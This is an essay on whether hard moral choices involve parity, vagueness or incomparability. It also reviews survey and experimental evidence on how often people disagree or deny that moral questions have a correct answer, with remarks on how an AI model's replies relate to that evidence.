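Broome argued that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. Suppose that A and B are incomparable, so B's claim is definitely not stronger than A's. If we keep adding months to A's expected survival, A's claim eventually becomes definitely stronger. There is no exact month at which this happens, so over some range of added months it is indeterminate whether A's claim is stronger. Broome's *collapsing principle* holds that if B's claim is definitely not stronger, and it isn't false that A's is, then A's is stronger. The principle therefore implies that A's claim is stronger within that range, which contradicts the indeterminacy. Broome concludes that we should give up the incomparability.

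The collapsing principle seems to be false. Rabinowicz gives a counterexample from Erik Carlson in which two philosophers, Alf and Beth, are equally good in every respect except that Alf has rhetorical skills. It is vague whether such skills make someone a better philosopher, but they certainly don't make him a worse one. So Beth definitely isn't better than Alf, and it is indeterminate whether Alf is better than Beth. The principle would imply that Alf is better, but that doesn't follow. Dorr and colleagues also reject the principle, although they share Broome's conclusion. A simpler argument for the vagueness view doesn't depend on the principle. Everyone already accepts that words like "better" are vague, so if vagueness can explain the hard cases, we don't need a fourth relation as well.

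### The case for parity

Even if the small-improvement argument succeeds, it shows only that A is not better, worse or equal. Chang needs a further argument that the two patients are still comparable, which she calls the *chaining argument*. Her own example compares Mozart's creativity with Michelangelo's through a series of progressively worse sculptors.

In a kidney version, we shorten A's expected survival a month at a time until the transplant would give A only a few weeks. B now clearly has the stronger claim, so the patients are comparable. Chang's principle is that if two very different things are comparable, a small change in one respect can't make them incomparable. So as we restore A's months one at a time, A and B remain comparable, even when A is back to the original number of years. If neither claim is then stronger and they are not equal, they must stand in a fourth relation.

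Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that Chang's argument is a sorites, the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. If "comparable" is vague, a chain of harmless-looking steps can lead from a true claim to a false one. If it is precise, someone who believes in incomparability can say that incomparability begins at some exact month, and Chang's principle just assumes that they are wrong. Chang denies that "comparable" is vague, but Elson's dilemma seems to hold either way.

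Rabinowicz makes sense of parity in a different way, by asking what we may or must prefer:

- A is better than B if you must prefer A.
- They are equally good if you must be indifferent.
- They are on a par if you may prefer A and you may instead prefer B.
- They are incomparable if you must have no preference and must not be indifferent either.

On this account, preferring A means being disposed to choose A, not believing that A is better. Otherwise, someone who preferred A while knowing that the patients were on a par would believe something false. The three rows in the table above could all be permissible preferences. Every row ranks A with the extra month above A without it, so the extra month is a real improvement. But some rows put B first and others don't, so B is on a par with A with or without the extra month.

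This clarifies the idea that reasonable people could choose differently without any of them being mistaken. It also yields fifteen possible relations between A and B rather than four, because preferring A, preferring B, being indifferent and having no settled attitude can each be permissible or not, and at least one of them must be permissible.

Dorr and colleagues object that the analysis conflicts with the ordinary logic of "better". Suppose you may prefer A or be indifferent, but may not prefer B. On Rabinowicz's account, A is then at least as good as B, and B is not at least as good as A. Normally it would follow that A is better, but his account denies this because you may be indifferent. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept this result. A critic could also ask how anyone knows which preferences are permissible, since someone who thinks that B's claim is stronger will say that fair-minded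 people should prefer B.

### How common are ties and parity?

Exact ties between very different considerations should be rare. At the end of his article on law, Dworkin proposed the *rarity thesis*, which holds that cases with no right answer are extremely rare, if they exist at all, in a developed legal system such as that of the United States or Britain. On his theory, judges look for the best justification of settled law, asking how well each candidate fits that law and how good it is as political morality. Two candidates may fit equally well where there are few settled rules. This becomes less likely as the number of rules grows, and political morality can usually break any tie in fit.

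He compared legal questions with questions about a character in a novel. Nothing in Dickens bears on whether David Copperfield had type-A blood, so within the story that question has no right answer. But the book contains a great deal of evidence about whether David would have forgiven a friend. A question is more likely to have no right answer when there is little relevant information.

The same reasoning applies to morality when many considerations matter and each can vary by small amounts. Suppose we could score the strength of every patient's claim from 0 to 100, with each score equally likely. If we use whole numbers, two patients chosen at random will tie about once in 100 pairs. If we score to one decimal place, they will tie about once in 1,000. But suppose that claims within 10 points of each other are on a par. Then about a fifth of all pairs are on a par, however finely we score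 them. (Chang would reject the idea of a single scale, so the scores are only a crude stand-in for her view.)

Exact ties therefore usually arise because the options are alike, as with the two children and the ticket, and rarely because different considerations happen to balance. A model that calls a question exactly tied should be able to identify the symmetry between the options.

The rarity of ties isn't evidence that parity is rare. Dworkin saw this difficulty for his own thesis. He thought some moral theories, such as one based on a right to equal concern and respect, don't allow ordinary ties. If a case had no right answer on such a theory, it would have to be because of "some more problematic type of indeterminacy or incommensurability". He didn't think anyone had shown this to be common, but he admitted he hadn't proved that no one could. Chang's parity is an attempt to describe one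 such type.

If ignorance explains our hesitation, then nearly every question has a right answer, and the main exceptions are symmetrical cases and any strict dilemmas. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl assume universal comparability and conclude that there is almost always one thing we ought to do, though it may often be vague which. Few philosophers argue that incomparability is common. Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, argued that no two things of value are incomparable. Rabinowicz suspects that the best examples of incomparability are tragic cases such as Sophie's, where both a preference and indifference seem impermissible. He allows that a weaker relation might be widespread, in which having no settled attitude is permissible but not required.

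Whether hard choices arise also depends on the moral theory. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that pure utilitarianism and strict rankings of principles supposedly produce none, but that most value systems people would want to give an AI are more pluralist.

Chang calls hard choices of this kind "ubiquitous". Her examples are mostly personal, such as careers, places to live and even haircuts, and we can't tell from them what share of moral questions involve options on a par. That share depends on how different two options can be before one is clearly better, which nobody has measured. People may bring mostly close cases to an adviser, so parity could be more common among the questions a model receives than among moral choices in general.

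### When is it acceptable to flip a coin?

If two options are exactly equal, a coin flip is a reasonable way to choose. In *Human in the Loop!*, a chapter proposing that AI systems be built to recognise parity, Chang also permits a coin flip under uncertainty, incomparability and vagueness. Under deep uncertainty, she says, you might as well be choosing between two black boxes. If the options are incomparable, the choice falls outside the scope of reason. If a concept is vague, you may sharpen it however you like. But she thinks a coin flip is never acceptable between options on a par. Her rule concerns only how the options relate to each other, so it still allows a coin flip for outside reasons, such as saving time.

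On Chang's view, you can instead *commit* to an option, which gives you a new reason to choose it. Someone torn between philosophy and law might commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, which then counts for more in her choice. She may also *drift*, for example into law because it is the path of least resistance. Chang regards both responses as rational.

Dorr and colleagues dispute the contrast between parity and vagueness that this rule depends on. A long series of careers could alternate between law and music and gradually improve, with no career seeming better or worse than the next. For any two neighbours, we are inclined to deny that one is good and the other isn't. But the first career is bad and the last is good, so there must be a change somewhere. Where it happens is as typical a case of vagueness as any, yet we aren't comfortable picking a point at random. So our reluctance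 to flip a coin over a hard choice doesn't show that the options are on a par. The comparison between them may be vague, in which case Chang's rule would permit the flip.

It is also hard to see why drifting into law is rational if flipping a coin is not, since neither involves any commitment. The rule also fits the case of the nurse's Saturdays better than the case of the kidney. If the patients' claims are on a par, a hospital could commit itself to the value of youth and give the kidney to A. B's family might reasonably ask why B should die because of the hospital's act of will. A lottery would at least give each patient an equal chance. Chang could count fairness as an outside reason to flip a coin, but then her rule would make little difference to choices between people with competing claims.

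Her permission to flip a coin under uncertainty needs limits. Flipping makes sense when we know nothing that favours either option and can't find out more. It makes much less sense if A is 80% likely to have the stronger claim, or if one mistake would be far worse than the other. Vagueness is also less straightforward than she suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that when it is indeterminate how two options compare, it is also indeterminate which choice is justified.

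Another problem is that repeated coin flips can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose a hospital has provisionally chosen A, who has the extra month of expected survival. It reopens the question, flips a coin and switches to B. This seems permissible if B is on a par with A. Then A's prognosis falls back by a month, the hospital flips again, and A gets the kidney after all. Each switch was to an option no worse than the one before, but the hospital has ended up with a worse outcome than it started with. Broome answers that someone who chooses B over the improved A has also, in effect, chosen B over the original A, and should stick to that decision unless they are willing to disown it. A chatbot with no memory of previous conversations has no earlier decision to stick to.

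## How often people disagree about moral questions

"People disagree about this" is the easiest of the four replies about the kidney to check, because anyone can run a survey. A model that gives this reply too readily will tell users that opinion is divided when nearly everyone agrees. Researchers have collected plenty of data on how often people disagree, but the results depend heavily on whom they ask and what they ask about.

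In the figures below, *near-consensus* means that at least 90% of respondents are on one side. A question splits *close to evenly* if an answer's *vote share*, the fraction of respondents who choose it, is between 40% and 60%. These cut-offs are arbitrary, and a few questions miss one by a single percentage point.

### Polls on what is morally acceptable

Every May the polling company Gallup asks Americans whether various behaviours are, in general, morally acceptable or morally wrong, regardless of whether they should be legal. In 2026, it interviewed 1,001 adults by telephone and asked roughly 750 of them about each behaviour. None of the 20 behaviours in Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* (2026) reached near-consensus. Extramarital affairs came closest, with 89% calling them wrong. Birth control was acceptable to 83%, down from 90% a year earlier, according to The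 Independent's *America grows more socially conservative* (2026).

People split close to evenly on at least nine of the 20, or 45%: abortion, doctor-assisted suicide, medical testing on animals, the death penalty, gambling, wearing fur, having a baby outside marriage, research on stem cells from human embryos, and changing one's gender.

The Pew Research Center got different results for the same country. *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) covers 15 behaviours, using two surveys from spring 2025 with 3,605 and 8,937 respondents. Respondents were close to consensus on four of the 15 (27%): 90% called affairs wrong, while only 4% said so of eating meat, 8% of contraception and 9% of IVF. They split almost evenly on whether two others (13%) were wrong: 47% said abortion was, and 52% said viewing pornography was.

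Part of the difference comes from the choice of behaviours and part from the answers offered. Pew offered "not a moral issue" as an answer, and these percentages count it as "not wrong". Half of Pew's respondents chose it for gambling, and only 29% called gambling wrong. Gallup records that answer only when someone volunteers it. 1% of Gallup's respondents volunteered it for gay and lesbian relations, whereas 37% of Pew's chose it for homosexuality.

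Pew Research Center's *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026) covers nine behaviours in 25 countries, with more than 30,000 respondents. Pew didn't ask respondents in India about pornography, which leaves 224 results. On the same measure, 40 of these (18%) showed near-consensus and 49 (22%) were close to even. In Sweden, five of the nine behaviours reached near-consensus and one split close to evenly. In Israel, none reached near-consensus and five split close to evenly.

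Combining survey results from two countries can create a split that exists in neither. In Sweden, 5% of people call homosexuality morally unacceptable, while 96% do in Nigeria. A poll of equal numbers of Swedes and Nigerians would find that almost exactly half call it unacceptable.

The World Values Survey asks people to rate how justifiable an action is from 1 (never) to 10 (always). King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023) counts ratings of 8 to 10 as "justifiable", 1 to 3 as "not justifiable" and anything between as "maybe". Abortion, euthanasia and casual sex were the only three of the 11 actions tracked in Britain that between 40% and 60% of people rated justifiable in 2022. Only about 2% said the same of dodging fares or claiming benefits they weren't entitled to, and 1% of cheating on taxes.

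These figures aren't directly comparable with Pew's because the middle category is so wide. In 2019, 17% of people in Japan rated abortion as justifiable, while in Pew's 2025 survey only 18% called it morally unacceptable, so the country looks strongly opposed in the first survey and strongly in favour in the second. Opinion may have changed in six years, but a simpler explanation is that many Japanese people hold a view between the two extremes.

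The World Values Survey also asks about stealing property. In the 2017 American data, which IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024) lists as raw counts, 86% of about 2,600 respondents rated it from 1 to 3, and 2.5% rated it from 8 to 10. So even theft falls a little short of near-consensus on this scale, though hardly anyone defends it.

### Professional philosophers

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results of a late-2020 survey of philosophers from around the world. Of those invited, 1,785 (23%) responded. Most of the questions were about topics such as free will and the nature of time, but six were practical moral questions. Two of these were about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In the standard case, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, you can save the five only by pushing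 a man off a bridge into its path.

| Question | Most popular answer | Opposing answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion in the first trimester, no special circumstances | Permissible, 82% | Impermissible, 13% | 5% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible, 75% | Permissible, 18% | 7% |
| Human genetic engineering | Permissible, 64% | Impermissible, 19% | 16% |
| Trolley, standard case | Switch, 63% | Don't switch, 13% | 23% |
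| Footbridge | Don't push, 56% | Push, 22% | 22% |
| Eating meat in ordinary circumstances | Permissible, 48% | Impermissible, 45% | 10% |

The percentages include people who only lean towards an answer, and respondents could endorse more than one. None of the six questions reached near-consensus, even if we leave out everyone who answered "other". On that count abortion comes closest, at about 86%. Only the question about eating meat was almost evenly divided between two opposing answers. (Most philosophers wouldn't push the man, but 56% falls inside the 40–60% band only because so many chose "other". Those who would not push outnumber those who would by more than two to one.)

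Philosophers are divided on different moral questions than the public is. Only 4% of Americans say that eating meat is wrong, while 45% of the philosophers think it impermissible or lean that way. If philosophers count as informed people, eating meat is a contested case, and a model that relied on a national poll would miss this. The American public is almost evenly split on abortion, while philosophers mostly agree with one another. Some of that gap may come from the wording, since the philosophers were asked about the first trimester, and Pew didn't specify a stage.

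A majority among philosophers does not establish which answer is right either. Bourget and Chalmers do not treat the results as a guide to the truth, because it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on it. People with certain views may also be more likely to become philosophers, or to enter a particular branch of philosophy. Among respondents who specialise in normative ethics, 49% supported vegetarianism or veganism, slightly more than among philosophers in general. That could be because studying ethics changes people's minds about meat, or because people who worry about animals are more likely to study ethics.

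### Quarrels on an internet forum

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe something they did, usually in a quarrel with family, friends or flatmates, and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters can blame the poster, the other person, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collected 32,766 of these stories from late 2018 and early 2019, with 626,714 verdicts. In one, the poster had closed the door on a salesman before he could speak, and all seven people who voted took the poster's side.

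In the portion of the stories for which Lourie and colleagues give a breakdown, 54% of verdicts blamed the other person and 30% blamed the story's author. About 9% blamed no one, 5% blamed everyone and 2% asked for more information. These shares of verdicts don't show how often voters disagreed about the same story. The totals would be the same if every story divided its voters 54 to 30, or if every story were unanimous and the other person were blamed in 54% of them.

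A better guide is their estimate of how well a predictor could do if it knew exactly how the forum's verdicts on each story tend to divide, but not how any particular person would vote. On average, the remaining uncertainty is about the same as for a story where 73% of voters give one verdict, 20% a second and 7% a third. This rules out nearly every story being unanimous, but it doesn't show what share are close to evenly split, because the average could come from many mildly divided stories or from a mixture of unanimous and evenly split ones.

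Individual stories are hard to classify because the median story has only eight verdicts. If 80% of the forum's members would blame the other person and 20% would blame the author, eight random voters would all agree about 17% of the time. So some stories that look like clear cases would look less clear if more people voted. The voters also aren't fully independent, since they can read earlier comments before giving a verdict.

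*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) uses a later sample with more votes per story. It covers 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and 684,360 comments, or about 30 per post. Each post gets a consensus score from 0.5, for an even split, to 1, for unanimity. The score uses only the two main verdicts, for or against the post's author, which made up 98.6% of all verdicts. In the *Scruples* breakdown, the other three verdicts made up about 16%. Either the forum's habits changed or the two groups of researchers extracted verdicts differently. In both cases, a measure of disagreement will depend on how it treats verdicts that blame no one.

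*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) instead uses the minority's share of the verdicts, which ranges from 0 to 0.5, and measures the commenters' certainty separately.

### Why there is no single base rate

Close-to-even splits make up at least 45% of Gallup's list, 13% of Pew's American list, 22% of its international results, and one or two of the philosophers' six questions, depending on how we classify the footbridge question. None of these figures is the overall rate at which people disagree about moral questions, because the questions are not a random sample of all moral questions.

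Pollsters choose questions that divide people. Evans and Corichi say they picked behaviours that are at least partly the subject of moral debate. They left out murder and stealing, which nearly everyone would call wrong, and asking for directions and picking up litter, which nearly everyone would accept. Pollsters would learn little from asking about such behaviours, but leaving them out makes people look more divided than they are.

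The forum has a different bias. People rarely post about conduct that nobody questions, so most stories start with at least one person who objects to what the poster did. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) points out that the forum's users are self-selected and that its rules prohibit posts about reproductive autonomy, revenge and violence. The rules therefore exclude both abortion, one of the most divisive topics in the polls, and violent assault, which would presumably get a near-unanimous verdict.

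Philosophers invent thought experiments to make two plausible principles conflict. The footbridge case would have been less useful, and probably less famous, if everyone had agreed about it for the same reason.

Selection can have a very large effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a town's residents face 1,000 moral questions in a month and that 20 of these, or 2%, would split them almost evenly. Residents post 15 of the 20 divisive questions on a local forum, but only 30 of the other 980, because the rest are too obvious to ask about. A third of the questions on the forum are therefore evenly split. If a pollster who wants an interesting newspaper story picks ten questions, six of them divisive, the rate is 60%, even though the residents' opinions haven't changed.

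Lourie and colleagues partly avoided this problem in a second dataset. They took short descriptions of actions from the forum, paired them at random, and asked five paid workers which action in each pair was less ethical. In one pair, the actions were telling a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in a library and putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. All five workers thought the first was worse. Across the pairs, a worker's answer was on average about as uncertain as it would be with an 80–20 split. Nobody wrote the pairs to be difficult, but the actions came from a forum for disputes, and comparing two unrelated actions is an odd task.

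There is no obvious way to count moral questions, so we can't fix the problem by listing them all and sampling from the list. "May I read my daughter's diary?" could be one question, or a thousand that differ in her age and in what I'm worried about. Most such questions never appear in a survey. For a chatbot, the most useful figure would be how often people disagree about the questions its own users ask, though those questions are also a selected sample.

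### Why people give different answers

People who give different verdicts may be assuming different facts. In the kidney case, one respondent may imagine that B's dependants have another parent to look after them, while another imagines that they will be left alone. The two might agree if the description included this detail. In the forum data, 2% of verdicts are requests for more information, from voters who noticed that a fact was missing. Many other voters presumably fill in missing facts without noticing.

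People can also interpret the same question differently. Only 9% of Americans call IVF wrong. But when Gallup asked about destroying frozen embryos created by IVF, 49% found it acceptable and 43% found it wrong. Anyone who approves of IVF but objects to destroying embryos must either be thinking of IVF that destroys none or not have thought about the embryos. Similarly, someone who says that stealing is sometimes justifiable may be thinking of a starving person who steals a loaf of bread.

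Some disagreements would remain even if the question were made completely clear, because people care about different things. Evans and Corichi found that 78% of white evangelical Protestants call abortion wrong, compared with 11% of atheists. The two groups probably disagree about some facts too, but a longer description of the case is unlikely to close a gap that size. Republicans and Democrats also differ over the death penalty, with 20% of Republicans and 48% of Democrats calling it wrong. It is harder to say how much of that gap comes from different values and how much from different beliefs about whether executions deter murder.

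Self-interest affects answers in less obvious ways. Forum voters usually have no stake in the quarrel, but they hear about it only from one of the parties, who has a reason to leave out embarrassing details. This may be one reason they blame the other person nearly twice as often as the author. Self-interest can also produce agreement. Most Americans eat meat, and it would be inconvenient for them to conclude that they shouldn't. This is a reason to put less weight on the 96% figure for people who have no moral objection, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

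Finally, some answers are careless. Pew checks for people who skip most questions or always pick the first or last option, and it removed three respondents from one of its two surveys for this reason. These checks catch only the most obvious cases. In the American data on stealing, 33 people answered that it is "always justifiable", as many as chose 8 and 9 combined. A few may hold that view, but others may have mixed up the ends of the scale. Researchers also introduce errors. When Lourie and colleagues checked their software by hand, they found that about 9% of the comments it had counted as blaming the author did not blame the author.

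Careless answers can't easily turn a consensus into an even split. If everyone agreed that an action was wrong but 10% of respondents chose "wrong" or "acceptable" at random, the poll would show 95% to 5%. For it to show 60% to 40%, 80% of respondents would have to answer at random. So a small minority may be noise, but a large one almost certainly means that respondents differ in their factual beliefs, interpretations, values or interests.

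These causes call for different responses from a model. If people are assuming different facts or reading the question differently, the model can ask the user for the missing detail, and the disagreement may disappear. If they have different values, more detail won't help, and "people disagree about this" is a fair description. Vote shares don't show which cause is responsible, so to find out, researchers have to ask people for their reasons, or change the description and ask again.

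### Split opinion on a question with a clear answer

Gallup has asked Americans since 1958 whether they approve of marriage between Black and white people. In 1991, 48% approved and 42% disapproved, about as close as opinion on abortion is now. By 2021, 94% approved. Most of that 94% would say that the 42% were wrong, not that the question had no right answer in 1991 and acquired one later. A chatbot in 1991 could truthfully have said that people disagreed about interracial marriage, but if it had added that there was no right answer, it would have been making the inference from disagreement that Dworkin criticised.

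The same poll shows that most people can agree and still be wrong. In 1958 only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. An AI that treated near-consensus as a sign that a moral question has a clear answer would have confidently advised an interracial couple not to marry.

Opinion can also move while a question is still in dispute. In 2008, Gallup found Americans split 48% to 48% on whether gay relations were morally acceptable. By 2022, 71% found them acceptable and 25% found them wrong, but by 2026 the figures were 62% and 33%. Gallup changed its wording slightly after 2008, from "homosexual relations" to "gay or lesbian relations", but that can't plausibly explain a shift of this size. If poll shares measured whether the question has a right answer, it would have had none in 2008 and one by 2022, and the case for one would have weakened since.

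Even without hindsight, we can know that some large majorities are wrong. In Indonesia, 93% of people call homosexuality morally unacceptable, compared with 5% in Germany. Unless moral truth varies from one country to another, as relativists believe, at least one country's majority is mistaken.

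## How often people hesitate or deny that there is a correct answer

Survey respondents can split evenly on a question even if none of them found it hard. Researchers can find out how often individuals see no answer by letting them decline to choose, asking them the same question again later, or asking them outright whether it has a correct answer. The rates vary widely, partly because these methods measure different things.

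### Letting people flip a coin

An *indecision option* is an answer such as "flip a coin" that lets a respondent decline to choose. McElfresh and colleagues showed the same 15 pairs of kidney patients to two groups. In one group, 62 people could pick either patient or flip a coin. In the other, 60 people had to pick a patient. The first group flipped the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or 30%. (Language models given similar cases rarely do, according to Dickerson and colleagues.)

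You might expect people to flip coins mainly over the pairs that divide opinion, but four of the pairs show how loose the connection is:

| Pair, in the order shown | Votes when nobody could flip | Share who flipped when they could |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth | 95% to 5% | 11% |
| Tenth | 90% to 10% | 56% |
| Fourth | 70% to 30% | 15% |
| Ninth | 72% to 28% | 40% |

More than half of the people who could flip a coin over the tenth pair of patients did so, yet 90% of those who had to choose picked the same patient. McElfresh and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Participants overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. Presumably they thought that one drink a week mattered, but not enough to decide who gets a kidney.

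This makes it hard to use coin flips to check whether people's comparisons fit the small-improvement pattern. Some people would flip a coin even between a patient and a slightly improved copy of the same patient. So if people flip a coin between two different patients, and still flip after one is slightly improved, they may nevertheless have thought the two exactly equal at first. Researchers would need to ask separately whose claim is stronger and who should get the kidney.

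Treating each coin flip as half a vote for each patient doesn't work either. This gives the more popular patient in each pair 77% of the first group's votes on average, compared with 83% in the group that had to choose. Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, the people who flipped coins would have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time if they had been made to choose, which means many of them were leaning towards one patient.

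### Why people flip

In a second study by McElfresh and colleagues, 132 people each judged 40 randomly generated pairs and could flip a coin. Of these, 26 never did. For each of the other 106, the researchers tested several mathematical models of indecision. Each model gives every patient a score, *u*, based on age, drinking and number of dependants, and gives the participant a threshold, *λ*. The models differ in when they predict a coin flip:

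| Reason for flipping | The participant flips when | Best fit for |
|---|---|---|
| Too similar | the gap between *u*(A) and *u*(B) is smaller than *λ* | 29 people (27%) |
| Both deserving | *u*(A) and *u*(B) are both above *λ* | 22 (21%) |
| Too different | the gap between *u*(A) and *u*(B) is larger than *λ* | 11 (10%) |
| Neither deserving | *u*(A) and *u*(B) are both below *λ* | 8 (8%) |
| Conflict | neither patient is ahead by at least *λ* on every attribute | 0 |

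The models also include random error, so a participant near the threshold will sometimes flip and sometimes choose. A small neural network fit another 30 people best. It did poorly for many of the others, probably because it had learned quirks of the few answers it was trained on. Two simpler models fit the remaining six best.

The exact shares deserve little weight, since the researchers had only 20 answers from each person to fit a model and another 20 to test it. It is also hard to see why anyone would flip a coin *because* one patient had a much stronger claim, so some of the good fits may be accidents. Still, no single reason fits everyone. Someone who flips because both patients seem deserving may think that one of them deserves the kidney more. Only the first reason resembles a belief that the claims are equal, and even that model allows for a small difference between them.

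### Asking the same person again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, gave the same people some of the same kidney cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They changed the order of the patients and their attributes to make repeated cases harder to recognise. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. Six pairs of patients, three meant to be easy and three meant to divide people, came up twice in every session.

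Participants gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time on average on the easy pairs, but only 86–88% of the time on the divisive pairs. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer on any of the six pairs.

One of the divisive pairs split the answers 53% to 47%, yet participants were 86% consistent on it. A person who answered at random twenty times would be only about 59% consistent. So the near-even split came mostly from people who steadily favored opposite answers, and much less from people who were undecided.

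Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. Participants had to confirm each choice, and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over their unusual answers. On the evenly split pair, these took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for their usual answers. The amount of information wasn't the problem either, since one of the easy pairs differed on all five attributes and people hardly ever changed their minds about it.

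Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave to each attribute. People changed their answers more often when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores (a correlation of 0.43). Part of that correlation may be an artifact, because the researchers estimated the weights from answers that included the repeated ones. Still, it is consistent with the longer response times and suggests that people waver most when a choice seems close to them.

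A choice can be close because the person is missing a fact, rather than because the options are tied. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about who should get a kidney. Six expressed uncertainty, and some said they might decide differently if they knew more about the patients. Four changed their opinions as they talked. Someone who changes an answer after thinking harder may be getting closer to the right one.

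### Asking whether there is a correct answer

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, asked people directly whether they believed that questions had a correct answer, which coin flips and changes of mind don't measure. In their second experiment, 71 Princeton undergraduates and five students from a nearby seminary rated their agreement with 26 statements, eight of them ethical. For each statement, they also said whether there could be "a correct answer as to whether this statement is true".

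| Topic of the statement | Said there was no correct answer |
|---|---|
| Robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday | 17% |
| Cheating on a lifeguard exam | 17% |
| Racial discrimination | 21% |
| False testimony | 34% |
| Giving anonymously to charity | 47% |
| Research on embryonic stem cells | 76% |
| Abortion | 78% |
| Assisted death | 83% |

Only nine of the 76 participants gave the same response for all eight statements. Most seemed to think that some moral questions have correct answers and others don't.

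The average for the eight statements was 47%, but that figure depends on which statements the researchers included. The same students also read a statement that humans evolved from more primitive primates, and 17% said it had no correct answer, the same percentage as for the bank robbery. Perhaps some of them doubted evolution or had a broad idea of what counts as opinion. Either way, we can't assume that 17% of people think there is no correct answer about whether robbing banks is wrong.

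How strongly people agreed with a statement only roughly predicted whether they thought it had a correct answer. They agreed about as strongly that giving to charity is good as that robbing the bank is bad, but they were nearly three times as likely to say that the charity statement had no correct answer. Beebe summarises later work by Goodwin and Darley in which people also treated condemnations of wrongdoing as more objective than praise for good deeds.

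### The effect of perceived consensus

People are much more likely to say that a moral statement is objectively true if they believe that most others accept it. Goodwin and Darley reported this correlation in 2012, and *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025) describes it as extremely high. The link is also causal, since people gave more objectivist answers about an issue when Goodwin and Darley led them to believe that there was more agreement about it.

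One explanation is that people treat agreement as evidence of an objective truth, and disagreement as evidence that there isn't one. If so, many of them are making the third-personal inference that Dworkin attacked, and their claims that a question has no right answer are not evidence independent of the disagreement. A model might therefore count the public dispute about euthanasia twice if it treated the dispute and most people's belief that euthanasia has no correct answer as separate evidence.

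Moss and colleagues suggest instead that people use these answers to show how much disagreement they will tolerate. Saying "we could both be right" is friendly when many of your neighbours disagree with you. In their experiments, participants saw someone who took the relativist position as more tolerant and empathic, and someone who took the objectivist one as more serious about morality. Participants also changed their answers when asked to impress a person who agreed or disagreed with them, but not when merely told that such a person would evaluate them. So people could use these answers to influence how others see them, but it is less clear that they do so when nobody has asked them to make a good impression.

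### What participants thought the question meant

Another common method is to tell people that someone disagrees with them and ask whether both could be right. Researchers count "yes" as a denial that there is one objective answer. Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, argue that many participants mean something else by "yes".

In Goodwin and Darley's first experiment, participants explained why they thought the other person disagreed. The original researchers discarded only seven of 102 responses because the participant had misunderstood the disagreement. Bush and Moss read 100 of the explanations again. They judged that 41% attributed the dispute to a difference in moral views, as the researchers had intended, while 44% attributed it to something else and 15% were unclear. One participant supposed that a person who didn't condemn the bank robbery must be imagining extreme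 circumstances. That participant may well have believed that the question had a correct answer once the circumstances were fixed. (The two sets of researchers read the same explanations very differently, so the exact figure depends on how strict the reader is.)

The most telling evidence comes from nonmoral questions. Bush and Moss cite a study by Beebe in which 45% of Americans said that two people who disagreed about whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday could both be correct, and 44% said the same about whether the number of stars in the universe is even. Only 8% said so about whether New York City is further north than Los Angeles, which anyone can look up.

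Hardly anyone can believe that Caesar both did and didn't drink the wine. Bush and Moss suggest that people meant that *either* person could be right, for all anyone knows. This answer expresses uncertainty, but researchers have counted it as a denial that there is a single truth. If nearly half of people answer this way about Caesar, a similar figure for a moral dispute isn't evidence that they think the dispute has no right answer.

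Asking more explicitly doesn't solve the problem. When Bush and Moss asked 57 Americans what it means to call moral truth "objective", at most three clearly gave the meaning researchers intend, that the truth doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Around 40% described something closer to the opposite, such as that everyone has their own view of what is moral.

### Better instructions and more options

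Pölzler and Wright (2019) tried to fix these problems in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*. (This Wright is a psychologist, not the philosopher who wrote about quandaries.) They explained to participants the difference between making a moral judgment and making a claim about the nature of morality, tested whether participants had understood it, and excluded about a third of them for reasons such as inattention or rushing. The remaining 117 took 45 minutes on average. Participants could also choose from a wider range of views, including that moral truth depends on one's culture, that it depends on the individual, and that there is no moral truth.

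On questions about morality in general, 77% of responses were *anti-realist*, meaning they denied that there are moral truths independent of what people think. On questions about particular statements, 89% were. Pölzler and Wright acknowledge that their results may reflect the kind of person who passes such checks, the amount of instruction, or the lack of extreme examples such as murder.

These figures can easily mislead someone who wants to know how often people say that a moral question has no right answer, because an anti-realist may still think that it has one. In the disputes about particular statements, both people came from the same culture, so the roughly 24% of responses that expressed cultural relativism implied that one of them was right and the other wrong. Another 42% implied that both were right, each by their own standards. Only about three in ten implied that neither was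 right, and most people who think that do so because of a general view about moral language or moral facts, rather than because they have found that the considerations on each side of the particular question balance.

The result also depends heavily on how researchers score the answers. Earlier studies counted people as believers in objective truth if they said that when two people from the same culture disagree, one of them must be wrong. When Pölzler and Wright scored their own data that way, the share of responses to particular statements that counted as belief in objective truth rose from 11% to 40%.

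The Princeton students were far more likely to deny a correct answer about abortion than about racial discrimination. The order reversed with the revised measures, which classed 86% of responses about abortion as anti-realist and 98% of those about racial discrimination. People may be sure that discrimination is wrong and also think that its wrongness depends on human standards, so the higher figure doesn't show that they see discrimination as the more open question.

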